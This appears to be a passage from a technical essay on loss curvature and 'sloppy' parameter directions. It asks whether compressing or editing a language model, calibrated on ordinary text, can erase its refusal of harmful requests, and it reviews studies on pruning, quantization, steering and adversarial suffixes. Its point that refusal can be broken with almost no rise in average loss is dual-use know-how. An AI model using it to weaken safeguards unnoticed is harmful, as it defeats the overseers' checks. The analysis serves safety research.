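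This is evidence about predictions during training, and only indirect evidence about the Hessian at the end of training. Mao and colleagues rely on earlier work for the Hessian, which found that its spectrum in deep networks is closely related to the spectrum of the inputs. They also mention other causes of sloppiness, unrelated to the covariance of the inputs. Symmetries between layers produce zero eigenvalues, and a smooth function of a single input variable can have a Fisher matrix whose eigenvalues decay geometrically.

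### Rare tokens and the curvature of their weights

Language data are uneven in their outputs too, since a few tokens are very common and most are rare. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, work out how this affects training, to explain why Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter, beats plain gradient descent by a larger margin on text than on images. They treat each possible next token as a class, and $\pi_k$ is the share of the data in class $k$.

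Their simplest model gives each class its own parameter and the loss $\tfrac12w_k^2$. The average loss is $\sum_k\pi_k\tfrac12w_k^2$, and its Hessian is a diagonal matrix with the class frequencies as its entries. After $t$ steps of gradient descent,

$$w_k^{(t)}=(1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)} .$$

Suppose the most common class makes up half the data and a rare one makes up 0.001%. With a step size of $\alpha=2$, the common class reaches its optimum in one step, while the rare class needs about 35,000 steps to get halfway. A much larger step size would make the common class unstable. Adam divides each step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, so the class frequency $\pi_k$ largely cancels.

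In a real model the classes compete for probability, so Kunstner and colleagues turn to a linear classifier with $c$ classes. It has one row of weights $w_k$ per class and converts the scores $w_k^\top x$ into probabilities $p_k(x)$ that sum to 1. For a single input, the block of the Hessian that belongs to row $k$ is

$$\nabla^2_{w_k}\ell=p_k(x)\,(1-p_k(x))\,xx^\top .$$

This expression doesn't contain the correct label. An input affects the curvature of row $k$ only to the extent that the model predicts class $k$ for it. If all the weights start at zero, every class has probability $1/c$ on every input, so all the blocks are identical and the untrained classifier has no stiff or sloppy classes, however uneven its data.

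Training changes this through what the paper calls an assignment mechanism. The assumption is that the model predicts class $k$ with some probability $p$ well above chance on examples of class $k$, and with roughly chance probability, of order $1/c$, on all other examples. The block for class $k$ is then

$$\nabla^2_{w_k}L=p(1-p)\,\pi_k\,\bar H^k+O(1/c),$$

where $\bar H^k$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the examples of class $k$. The curvature of a class's weights is now proportional to its frequency.

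The proposition covers only classes whose frequency $\pi_k$ is large compared with $1/c$. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $1/c$ is 0.00001, which is also the share of harmful requests in our example. At that frequency the remainder can be as large as the main term, so the formula no longer shows how curvature depends on frequency.

The factor $p(1-p)$ causes saturation, so a class the model predicts confidently has less curvature than its frequency alone would suggest. Kunstner and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect when they tracked the blocks of a linear model during training with Adam. Curvature was unrelated to frequency at the start and became correlated with it later, but the rare classes deviated slightly from the trend because Adam had already fitted them more closely.

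In the training experiments, the researchers tracked the loss separately for each frequency group. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on all of them. To test whether frequency was the cause, the researchers created the same imbalance in a dataset of handwritten digits. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each by copying digits and stamping a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half of the data. An image classifier showed a similar gap when it was trained on photographs whose class frequencies followed those of words.

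The gap also appeared when every step used the full dataset, so small batches that miss the rare classes can't fully explain it. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved gradient descent, as expected from the mixture rule. But if all the examples are nearly orthogonal to one another, the model learns each of them independently and gradient descent fits every class quickly, so rarity alone isn't enough to cause the problem.

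Harmful requests are rare in a different way from rare tokens. A refusal can consist entirely of common words such as "I" and "cannot", and only their combination with a certain kind of request is unusual. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that whole sentences, and the rules needed to understand a paragraph, may also have very uneven frequencies, but they didn't test this.

### Many rare things together

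A single rare class has little influence on the average loss, but many rare classes together can make up much of the data. Under Zipf's law, a standard approximation for language, a word's frequency is proportional to one over its rank. With 100,000 tokens, the 240 most common would account for about half of all text. The other half would be spread over more than 99,000 tokens, each making up at most about 0.035% of the text. Slow learning on rare tokens therefore shows up clearly in a language model's average loss, whereas slow learning on the rare class would hardly be visible in a two-class problem with a ratio of 99 to 1.

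The same holds for sloppy directions. A model might receive 10,000 kinds of rare request, each with a share of 0.00001 and its own parameter that works like $b$. Changing one of these parameters by 0.2 raises the average loss by 0.00002 nats, but changing all of them by 0.2 raises it by 0.2 nats. Each parameter is still sloppy, and so is every unit direction that mixes them, with a curvature of only 0.001. The loss rises more because the combined step is 20 units long instead of 0.2.

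So an engineer who deletes thousands of sloppy parameters at once may see a clear rise in the average loss, even though each was correctly labeled. That rise reflects the combined effect of the deletions. Damage to a single rare behavior can still go unnoticed, since damage to refusal alone adds only 0.00002 nats.

### When rare inputs share directions with common ones

Dilution hides a rare behavior only if it depends on directions that common inputs leave alone. Provided that harmful requests don't have negative curvature along $v$, the mixture rule gives

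$$v^\top Hv\ \ge\ (1-p)\,v^\top H_{\text{common}}\,v .$$

A direction that common inputs make stiff therefore stays stiff, however rare the other inputs are. For example, if refusal relied entirely on the weights a model uses to understand ordinary English, any change that broke refusal would also worsen the model's predictions on ordinary text and raise the average loss.

Partial overlap is less reassuring. Suppose the loss on harmful requests is $\tfrac12(100)(0.6a+0.8b)^2$, so refusal depends on both parameters. Several changes to $a$ and $b$ would then raise this loss by 2 nats.

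| Change | Rise in loss on harmful requests | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ by 0.333 | 2 | 0.056 |
| $b$ by 0.25 | 2 | 0.00002 |

Someone watching the average loss would notice the change to $a$ but miss the change to $b$. Overlap protects a behavior against changes in the directions it shares with common inputs, but changes in the other directions it depends on can still break it. The stiffness of $a$ also doesn't show that refusal depends on $a$, because nearly all of that stiffness comes from common inputs. Researchers can investigate how much overlap a real model has by measuring curvature on harmful requests separately.

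### Prediction variance

Scientists who fit sloppy models to data have long faced a version of this problem. Their data leave some combinations of parameters loosely determined, and they need to know how far that uncertainty affects a prediction. Gutenkunst and colleagues give the standard estimate. If $g$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters, and $F$ is the Fisher matrix of all the data together, the variance of the prediction is

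$$\sigma^2=g^\top F^{-1}g=\sum_i\frac{(g^\top v_i)^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where the sum runs over the eigenvectors $v_i$ of $F$ and their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Dividing by a tiny eigenvalue produces a large variance, but only if $g$ has a component along that eigenvector. Sloppy directions matter exactly when the prediction depends on them.

In the regression version of the two-parameter example, with measurement noise of variance 1 and a million inputs, the Fisher matrix has entries of about 1,000,000 for $a$ and 1,000 for $b$. A prediction for a common input has $g=(1,0)$ and a variance of 0.000001. A prediction for a harmful request has $g=(0,10)$ and a variance of $100/1{,}000=0.1$. This is the same variance as the average of ten measurements, because a million inputs are expected to include only ten harmful requests, and the other inputs contribute nothing to this prediction.

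The weights of a trained network are known exactly, so there is no uncertainty of this kind about them. But the same expression also describes how far a behavior can change without much effect on the average loss. Suppose a weight change $d$ may raise the average loss by at most $\varepsilon$, so that $\tfrac12d^\top Hd\le\varepsilon$. The largest possible change in an output with gradient $g$ is then

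$$\max_d\,g^\top d=\sqrt{2\varepsilon\;g^\top H^{-1}g},$$

and the change that achieves it points along $H^{-1}g$. For $\varepsilon=0.00002$, the output on a common input can move by at most 0.006. The output on a harmful request can move by 2, which corresponds to the familiar step of 0.2 in $b$ and costs 2 nats. A small loss budget therefore limits common behavior tightly and refusal hardly at all.

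Both formulas rely on the quadratic approximation, which is least reliable in sloppy directions. Gutenkunst and colleagues prefer to sample many parameter settings that fit the data and compute the prediction for each.

Collective fitting can give good predictions despite loosely determined parameters because it leaves errors mainly along sloppy directions, where the measured behavior doesn't change. Measuring each parameter separately leaves errors unrelated to those directions, so some fall along stiff ones. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst and colleagues conclude that separate measurements must be both very precise and complete, since one poorly known parameter can make a prediction useless.

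All of this depends on the conditions that produced the data. The loss in that paper averages over every molecule in a model and, where feasible, every experimental condition that the model's original authors considered.

### Choosing data that make sloppy directions stiff

A direction that is sloppy under one mix of conditions might be stiff under others. Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, using the 48-parameter model of growth-factor signaling in rat cells. They simulated 164,500 possible experiments, which combined different doses of two growth factors with hundredfold increases or decreases in up to three proteins. The Hessian for a set of experiments is the sum of the Hessians for the individual experiments, so they could search for sets that together constrained every direction.

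The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter directions to within 10%. Adding whichever experiment helped most at each step determined all 48 with five experiments. Neither 20 experiments chosen at random nor the 20 that were most informative on their own did so, because the experiments had to be informative about different directions.

The enzymes in the model show why unusual conditions help. The speed of such a reaction is proportional to

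$$\frac{k_{\text{cat}}\,S}{K_M+S},$$

where $S$ is the concentration of the molecule that the enzyme acts on and the other two symbols are parameters. When $S$ is far below $K_M$, the speed depends almost entirely on the ratio $k_{\text{cat}}/K_M$. Raising both parameters by the same proportion then changes nothing measurable, so that combination is sloppy. If a cell produces far more of the molecule than usual, $S$ approaches $K_M$ and the two parameters have separate effects. Apgar and colleagues found that several of the chosen experiments did this. They warn that a prediction that depends on an undetermined direction, such as the effect of a drug, could be badly wrong.

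The paper started a dispute about what had reduced the uncertainty. In *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"*, Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011) attribute part of the reduction to a much larger number of effective data points. In *Reply to Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"*, Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011) maintain that uncertainty depends closely on the set of experiments and that the parameters can be known in principle.

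The two positions are compatible because the amount of data and the mix of data affect the eigenvalues differently. A hundred times as many inputs from the same distribution raise every eigenvalue of the total Fisher matrix a hundredfold and leave their ratios unchanged. In the two-parameter example, that would shrink the variance of both predictions, but $a$ would still be a thousand times stiffer than $b$. Only a different mix of inputs can change that ratio. With enough data, even a sloppy model can have every parameter well determined, which is the central claim of *Sloppy models can be identifiable*.

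Apgar and colleagues had also used the true parameter values to select the experiments, which no laboratory could do. Hagen, White and Tidor (2013), in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, selected experiments without using the true values. They began with rough estimates from one ordinary experiment, used them to choose the next experiment, refitted the model and repeated the process. Six more experiments brought the estimated uncertainty of all 48 parameters below 10%. Predictions for untested conditions also converged to the true values. However, the same model had generated the data, so it was guaranteed to be able to fit them.

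In *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) dropped that guarantee. They replaced the simplified enzyme reactions with a more detailed mechanism, which raised the number of parameters from 48 to 70, and used this larger model as a stand-in for a real cell. They chose its parameters so that the simplification should have caused errors of no more than 10% in any single reaction. Then they simulated the five experiments from the 2010 paper and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results.

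A good model would have had a total squared error of about 7,000 on the 7,000 data points, but the best fits never got below 96,000. White and colleagues estimate that the effective error bars on the data grew from 10% to almost 40%, enough to cover nearly the whole range of possible predictions. The simplified model had predicted the original experiments well because those experiments were insensitive to the details it left out. The five new experiments made some of those details matter, and explaining the data now required about 60 parameter combinations.

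That failure arises when someone refits a simplified model to unusual conditions. Computing the Hessian of a language model on harmful requests doesn't change its weights, so it doesn't carry the same risk. But the result does show that good performance under one set of conditions is weak evidence about what matters under another.

White and colleagues recommend comparing models of different complexity instead of concentrating on the parameters of one. Another option is to choose data that will improve a particular prediction. *Trajectory-oriented Bayesian experiment design versus Fisher A-optimal design* (2012) compares a method based on predicted behavior with one that uses the Fisher matrix to reduce parameter uncertainty. In a 12-parameter model of transport inside cells, with several sloppy parameters, the prediction-based method reduced uncertainty more in both the predictions and the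 parameters. Its local approximation and unreliable initial estimates made the Fisher-based method less effective.

Information matching goes directly from a required precision to a choice of data. If a prediction with gradient $g$ may have a variance of at most $\tau^2$, it is enough to collect data whose Fisher matrix satisfies

$$F\succeq\frac{gg^\top}{\tau^2},$$

meaning that $F$ is at least as large as the matrix on the right along every direction. To see why, apply this inequality along the vector $F^{-1}g$. The left side becomes $g^\top F^{-1}g$, which is the variance $\sigma^2$, and the right side becomes $\sigma^4/\tau^2$, so $\sigma^2\le\tau^2$. The matrix on the right is zero in every direction that doesn't affect the prediction, so the data can leave those directions sloppy.

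In the two-parameter example, reducing the variance of the prediction on harmful requests to 0.01 takes 100 harmful requests and no common inputs. Sampling from the natural mix would take about ten million inputs to reach the same variance. Targeted sampling requires already knowing which behavior to protect and having examples of the inputs that should trigger it.

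## What is lost when directions called sloppy are removed

Researchers who don't know in advance which behavior to protect can instead remove the directions that look sloppy on ordinary text, then test the model on many tasks to see what it can no longer do. If low average curvature meant that a direction was unimportant, removing these directions would have little effect on the results.

Suppose the weights have a component $c$ along a direction with curvature $\kappa$. Removing the direction sets that component to zero, which moves the weights a distance $|c|$. The quadratic estimate of the resulting rise in loss is $\tfrac12\kappa c^2$, so a low curvature doesn't guarantee a small rise if the component is large.

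### Splitting a weight matrix by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues ran this kind of test on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training data, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They needed the whole range of curvatures, including the lowest, so they used K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher matrix of a single weight matrix.

Suppose a weight matrix $W$ receives activations $a$ from the layer below, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. For a single token, the gradient with respect to $W$ is then $ga^\top$. Choose a unit vector $u$ on the output side and a unit vector $v$ on the input side. The matrix $uv^\top$ is a direction in weight space, and the Fisher curvature along it is

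$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top g)^2(v^\top a)^2\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top g)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v^\top a)^2\big].$$

K-FAC approximates the Fisher by treating activations $a$ and gradients $g$ as independent, so it needs only two fairly small matrices, $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. Merullo and colleagues estimated them from about 20 million tokens of OLMo's training mixture, sampling the labels from the model, as the true Fisher requires.

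Each eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, pairs with each eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalue $\mu_j$. The pair has curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$, and together the pairs form the curvature basis, in which

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j .$$

To edit the matrix, the researchers sort the pairs by curvature, keep them from the top until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set $C_{ij}$ to zero for the rest. For example, if the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for $G$ and 9 and 1 for $A$, the four curvatures are 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first makes up 72% of the total, so a threshold of 60% keeps only that pair.

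The rule ignores the size of the coefficient $C_{ij}$. Removing a component with curvature 4 and coefficient 1 should raise the loss by 2, while removing one with curvature 36 and coefficient 0.1 should raise it by only 0.18. The edit therefore tests whether low-curvature components matter, but it isn't designed to remove the components whose deletion would raise the loss least.

Merullo and colleagues searched over layers and thresholds, and chose layers 23, 24 and 25 and a threshold of 60%. They edited only the gate and up projections of the feed-forward blocks in those layers.

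### What the edited model could no longer do

To measure memorization, the researchers collected passages from the training data that the model could recite. They gave the model 64 tokens from a passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 48. The original model did this for 99.9% of the test passages, and the edited model for 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which were not used to choose the edit, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

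Perplexity on other text rose from 19.04 to 22.84. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by about 0.18 nats per token. Each removed component was sloppy on its own, but deleting them together noticeably raised the loss, which is consistent with the earlier calculation involving thousands of rare directions.

The damage to other abilities was uneven.

| Ability | Share of original performance after the edit |
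|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Math | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

After the edit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 incorrectly, getting 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on a test of Boolean logic rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

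Accuracy on factual questions fell mainly when the model had to recall the answer itself. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it fell from 78.0% to 64.8%, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included a relevant encyclopedia article. Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of fact. It hardly changed for the largest city of a country, but fell by 78% relative to the original for the chief executive of a company. The ordering by rarity is approximate, since Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

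The comparison with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which individual weights to delete to remove listed passages, suggests that losing memorized text does not automatically damage arithmetic. BalancedSubnet reduced recitation of training text to 6.0% but left accuracy on GSM8K at 61.0%. However, it also left 60% of the historical quotations intact, so it removed less memorized material overall.

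Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier in which 10% of the training images had random labels, which the network could learn only by memorizing them. Removing low-curvature components from its first and last feed-forward blocks cut the share of these images that received their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%. The sloppy components in this network therefore controlled a specific behavior, the recall of memorized labels. Removing them also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%.

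A simpler edit weakens the case that curvature is needed to find such components. The researchers used singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix in layer 21 into components ordered by size, then removed the smallest, so the ranking required no data. On the 7B model, this did about as well as K-FAC, reducing exact recitation to 3.0% on training text and 17.5% on quotations, with a perplexity of 22.49. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the image classifier and, on quotations, in a smaller language model.

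### Sharp for one example, flat on average

The finding that memorization depends on directions with low curvature seems to contradict earlier studies, which associated memorized examples with high curvature. If a model has stored a particular passage, a small change to the weights that store it can sharply raise the loss on that passage.

Merullo and colleagues answer that the sharp directions differ from example to example. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages. The loss on each passage has a curvature of 100 along a private direction, where the losses on all the other passages are flat, and a curvature of 1 along a direction shared by all the passages. Averaging over the passages leaves the shared curvature at 1 but reduces each private curvature to 0.1. A passage's private direction is therefore a hundred times stiffer than the shared one in that passage's own loss, but ten times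 sloppier in the average loss.

Merullo and colleagues write that the idiosyncratic directions "largely cancel" in the average. Strictly, a Fisher matrix can't produce such cancellation, because every example contributes zero or positive curvature along every direction. Averaging instead dilutes the contributions, as the mixture rule requires, so the curvature isn't lost and can still be measured on the right example.

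Saturation may add to the effect, because a model that reproduces a passage perfectly gives most of its tokens a high probability. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

### Does the result extend to refusal?

Merullo and colleagues tested recitation, factual recall, arithmetic and reasoning, but not refusal, and no published follow-up appears to have tested it either. Any claim that their edit would remove refusal is an inference.

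Rarity is the main reason to expect directions that matter for harmful requests to look sloppy. Twenty million tokens in sequences of 512 are about 39,000 sequences. If one sequence in 100,000 contained a harmful request, there would be a 68% chance of seeing none. K-FAC can underestimate the curvature further because it assumes that activations and gradients are independent. For example, a component might have $(u^\top g)^2=10$ and $(v^\top a)^2=10$ on harmful requests and zero for both on everything else. If harmful requests make up a share $p$ of the data, the true curvature is $100p$, but K-FAC gives $(10p)(10p)=100p^2$. With $p=0.00001$, the true value is 0.001, as for $b$ in the two-parameter example, and the K-FAC value is 0.00000001. The extra factor of $p$ appears because K-FAC averages the activations and gradients separately, which ignores that the rare activations and the rare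 gradients occur together.

However, refusal may not be stored as memorized passages are. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, build on earlier work which found that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in their internal activations. Erasing that direction makes a model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Chhabra and Khalili found that this still holds in compressed models. If many harmful requests rely on the same mechanism, their curvature should add up once enough of them are in the sample. The private directions of 1,000 memorized passages would stay sloppy even in a sample that contained nothing else. (A direction in activation space isn't a direction in weight space, though, and many different weight changes could affect the same activation.)

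Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memorized passages completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back. They used labeled memorized passages to decide which layers to edit, and they warn that K-FAC may estimate the smallest eigenvalues poorly. They can't say why arithmetic performance drops. The model may have memorized sums, or it may have a precise mechanism for arithmetic that few other inputs use, and average curvature would be low in both cases.

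Other researchers use K-FAC for the opposite purpose, to find directions in which a model can learn new behavior. *CrispEdit* (2026) projects edits to a language model onto low-curvature directions to preserve its general abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) computes curvature before training and confines the whole weight change to low-curvature directions. In tests on math, programming and unlearning selected material, this improved the trade-off between gaining or removing one ability and keeping the others. Both methods rely on directions that barely affect a general loss but can still change what the model does. An engineer who later removed low-curvature components from such a model might also remove the new behavior.

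*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) studies curvature and refusal together, but in activations instead of weights. Its experiments use steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to shift its behavior. In a Qwen model, steering lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 78% to between 36% and 44%. Removing the high-curvature part of the vector, which shortened the vector by less than 3%, raised the refusal rate to between 88% and 98%. A Llama model showed a similar reversal. Here the high-curvature part caused most of the drop in refusal, so one can't assume that only low-curvature changes put refusal at risk. Each condition had only 50 completions.

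### Pruning with general data and with refusals

Many pruning methods use a small calibration set, usually ordinary text, to estimate which weights can be removed with the least damage to the model. If the calibration set contains no harmful requests, the estimate doesn't account for a weight's role in refusing them, so pruning can remove weights that are needed only for refusal.

Pruning methods differ in how closely their scores relate to curvature. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights and uses no data. Wanda, a popular alternative, gives the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ the score

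$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input feature $j$ over the calibration tokens. Deleting the weight changes output $i$ by $W_{ij}x_j$ on each token, so the total squared change is $W_{ij}^2\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2$, which is the square of the score. Wanda therefore ranks weights by a real error, but it is the error in one layer's output, with every output counted equally. The score contains no gradient of the language model's loss, so it can't register that some outputs matter more than others. In K-FAC's terms, it uses the diagonal of $A$ and ignores $G$.

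Chhabra and Khalili used Wanda to remove half the weights from two chat models, comparing two calibration sets. The general set was Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, with its safety-related prompts removed. The other contained harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark, paired with refusals written by the Llama 2 chat model. They then measured the attack success rate on 100 other AdvBench prompts, first as plain requests and then with adversarial suffixes, which are strings optimized to make a model comply.

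| Model | Pruning | Plain harmful prompts | With adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Wanda, refusals | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B | Wanda, general data | 17% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | magnitude | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Wanda, refusals | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Wanda, general data | 4% | 13% |

Calibrating on refusals preserved more safety under attack in both models, but on plain prompts it made no difference for Llama 2 and a difference of three prompts out of 100 for Llama 3. Half the weights can therefore be removed, using data with no harmful requests to choose them, with almost no loss of refusal on plain prompts. This loss is much smaller than the two-parameter example would suggest. The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of data share features. Wanda scores a weight using the activity of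 its input feature, and a feature that refusal needs may also be active on ordinary text.

The difference under attack is consistent with a smaller margin between refusing and complying. A model with a smaller margin can still refuse a plain request, but an adversarial suffix succeeds against it more often. However, the experiment didn't measure this margin. The calibration and test prompts also came from the same benchmark, so calibrating on refusals might help less with other kinds of request.

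Magnitude pruning did far worse, and calibration data can't explain that, since magnitude pruning uses none. Part of the 60% may be general damage, because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the response lacked standard refusal phrases, and incoherent text could meet that test. They left magnitude pruning out of the Llama 3 results because the pruned model had lost so much of its performance.

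Evidence from models that take images as well as text is more mixed. In *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, Li, Wang and Duan (2026) compared how magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT (which uses second derivatives of each layer's output error) affected the share of harmful queries that received a safe response when the prompt included a safety instruction. Removing half the weights with any of the three methods lowered the average share from 78.0% to between 70% and 71% for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, but raised it from 86.6% to between 88% and 96% for InstructBLIP.

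The paper's own method scores weights by how much more strongly the input features respond when the safety instruction is present. At the same sparsity, it reached 83.5% on LLaVA and 96.5% on InstructBLIP. The method changes both the scoring formula and the calibration comparison, so the gain can't be credited to the data alone. The three benchmarks also contain only harmful queries. A model too damaged to answer anything usefully would look very safe on them, which may explain some of InstructBLIP's improvement.

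Refusal isn't always among the first abilities lost, either. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four models with one to two billion parameters, choosing the layers that changed their inputs least. This criterion uses activations, not gradients or curvature. The models kept at most 7% of their original scores in math and in calling software functions. They kept between 29% and 64% of their safety score, which rewards refusing unsafe prompts and answering benign ones, after correcting for the half marks a model would get by refusing at random. The safety score looked much more robust before this correction. Even with it, most other abilities declined more than safety in most of the models.

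Pruning can make a model safer if it removes weights that contribute to unsafe output. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) finds and deletes such weights. The rate of unsafe responses fell from 24.2% to 4.33% in one Mistral model and from 15.8% to 3.83% in a larger one, while general usefulness held up. The weights behind harmful answers can be as expendable for general performance as those behind refusals, so deleting expendable weights could make a model safer or less safe.

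The scores used for pruning may also be poor guides to where safety is fragile. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added random noise to one layer at a time and recorded the rise in a safety loss. For small noise of scale $\rho$, the average rise is

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[f(\theta+\rho v_\ell)\big]-f(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_\ell),$$

where $H_\ell$ is the Hessian of the safety loss within layer $\ell$. The slope drops out because the noise is as likely to point one way as the other. Measured like this, or by quantizing a layer, sensitivity varied across the layers in a different pattern from the scores that Wanda and SNIP (a method based on weights and gradients) produce on alignment data. Choosing safety data is thus no guarantee of finding the fragile layers, because the scoring formula matters as well.

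### Quantization and the choice of calibration data

Quantization keeps every weight but gives each one a small rounding error. Calibrated methods steer these errors into directions where they appear to do little harm, judging by a sample of text.

Chhabra and Khalili found that quantization caused less disruption than pruning. After quantization, the direction that controls refusal arose at the same layer and token position as before, even when the calibration set was the Pile, a general text collection. In most of the pruned models, it had moved. Their pruning removed 50% of the weights, a drastic change, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two techniques differ at equal damage to general performance.

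*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) describes conflicting findings about how quantization affects safety. Some earlier studies found that moderate quantization made models harder to attack, others found that it weakened refusal, and one found that it improved resistance to attacks transferred from other models but reduced resistance to direct ones. In the paper's own experiments, quantization consistently reduced safety, especially in Korean and Arabic. Calibration could contribute to such a gap between languages if the sample is mainly English, though weaker safety training in Korean and Arabic would also produce one.

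Keeping selected weights at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4 reduced the damage. The selection compares squared gradients on harmful prompts with squared gradients on ordinary instructions, which amounts to comparing the diagonals of two empirical Fisher matrices. This is closer to a curvature method than Wanda is, but it leaves out all interactions between weights and, like the empirical Fisher in general, is unreliable when the model's answers are confident.

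*Q-realign* (2026) uses quantization to recover safety that chat models lost during fine-tuning. It quantizes the models in a way that aims to restore the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in their activations. The share of harmful responses averaged 7.64%, about five percentage points lower than with the best competing defense. Because the method changes the quantization objective, the result doesn't show what changing the calibration data alone would achieve.

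Very small models may tolerate less compression. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that refused a harmful request at 16 bits but answered it at 4 bits, without any attack. Removing only 10% to 20% of the weights by magnitude pruning also weakened refusals in such models. The paper attributes this to alignment being stored in small weights, which magnitude pruning removes first. The behavioral results don't establish that explanation, but research on where training changes the weights is relevant to it.

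### Where post-training changes the weights

A model learns to refuse in post-training, after it has learned to predict text. If post-training stored new behavior in directions that the pretrained model hardly uses, compression calibrated on ordinary text would be especially likely to damage that behavior.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it generates its own answers and is rewarded for those that pass an automatic check, such as a test of the final number in a math problem. Supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% of the stored weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged.

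Part of this contrast comes from rounding. The models store weights in a coarsely spaced 16-bit format, so rounding can erase a tiny update. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. The location of the visible changes was more informative, because five reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed the same weights more often than chance would predict.

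To describe which weights changed, the researchers approximated each pretrained matrix by its largest singular components and called the largest entries of that approximation principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance and small weights more often. Supervised fine-tuning tended to change the principal weights, and it rotated the leading singular directions more than reinforcement learning did. When the researchers allowed reinforcement learning to change only the principal half of the weights, training went badly. Allowing it to change only non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, gave nearly the same result as training all the weights.

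Their explanation starts from the limit that reinforcement learning places on how far the model's output distribution moves in one step. If the KL divergence between the distributions before and after the step can be at most $K$, and the Fisher curvature along a direction is $\kappa$, a step in that direction can be at most about $\sqrt{2K/\kappa}$ long. In the two-parameter example, a limit of $K=0.0001$ allows a step of 0.014 along $a$ and 0.45 along $b$, and a step of 0.45 along $b$ is enough to break refusal. If the training prompts contain no harmful requests, the limit doesn't restrict movement along $b$ at all. Whether the weights actually move along $b$ depends on the slope of the reward in that direction.

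Zhu and colleagues describe the updates as following low-curvature directions, but they didn't measure curvature because they thought it would take too much computation for models that generate long answers. They used principal weights as a substitute and justified this with earlier experiments in which disturbing those weights sharply reduced reasoning performance.

The singular values of a weight matrix and the curvature of a loss can disagree completely. Take a single linear layer with the weights

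$$W=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

and inputs that vary only along the second axis. The first singular value is a hundred times the second, yet changing the weights in the first column has no effect on any output, so the loss has zero curvature there. All the curvature lies in the second column. As in the earlier regression, the Hessian of the squared error depends on the inputs and doesn't contain $W$ at all. In trained networks the two may often agree, because training tends to build large weights where the inputs vary. That would explain why removing small singular components worked so well on memorized text, but Merullo and colleagues didn't test the alignment directly.

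Zhu and colleagues also rotated or permuted the weights of some layers in ways that left the model's function unchanged, then repeated the training. In those layers, the weights that changed overlapped with those that had changed in an ordinary run only at chance level. Where the updates occur therefore depends on the pretrained weights rather than on fixed positions in the matrix. But the rotation moves the curvature along with the weights, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two determines where the updates occur.

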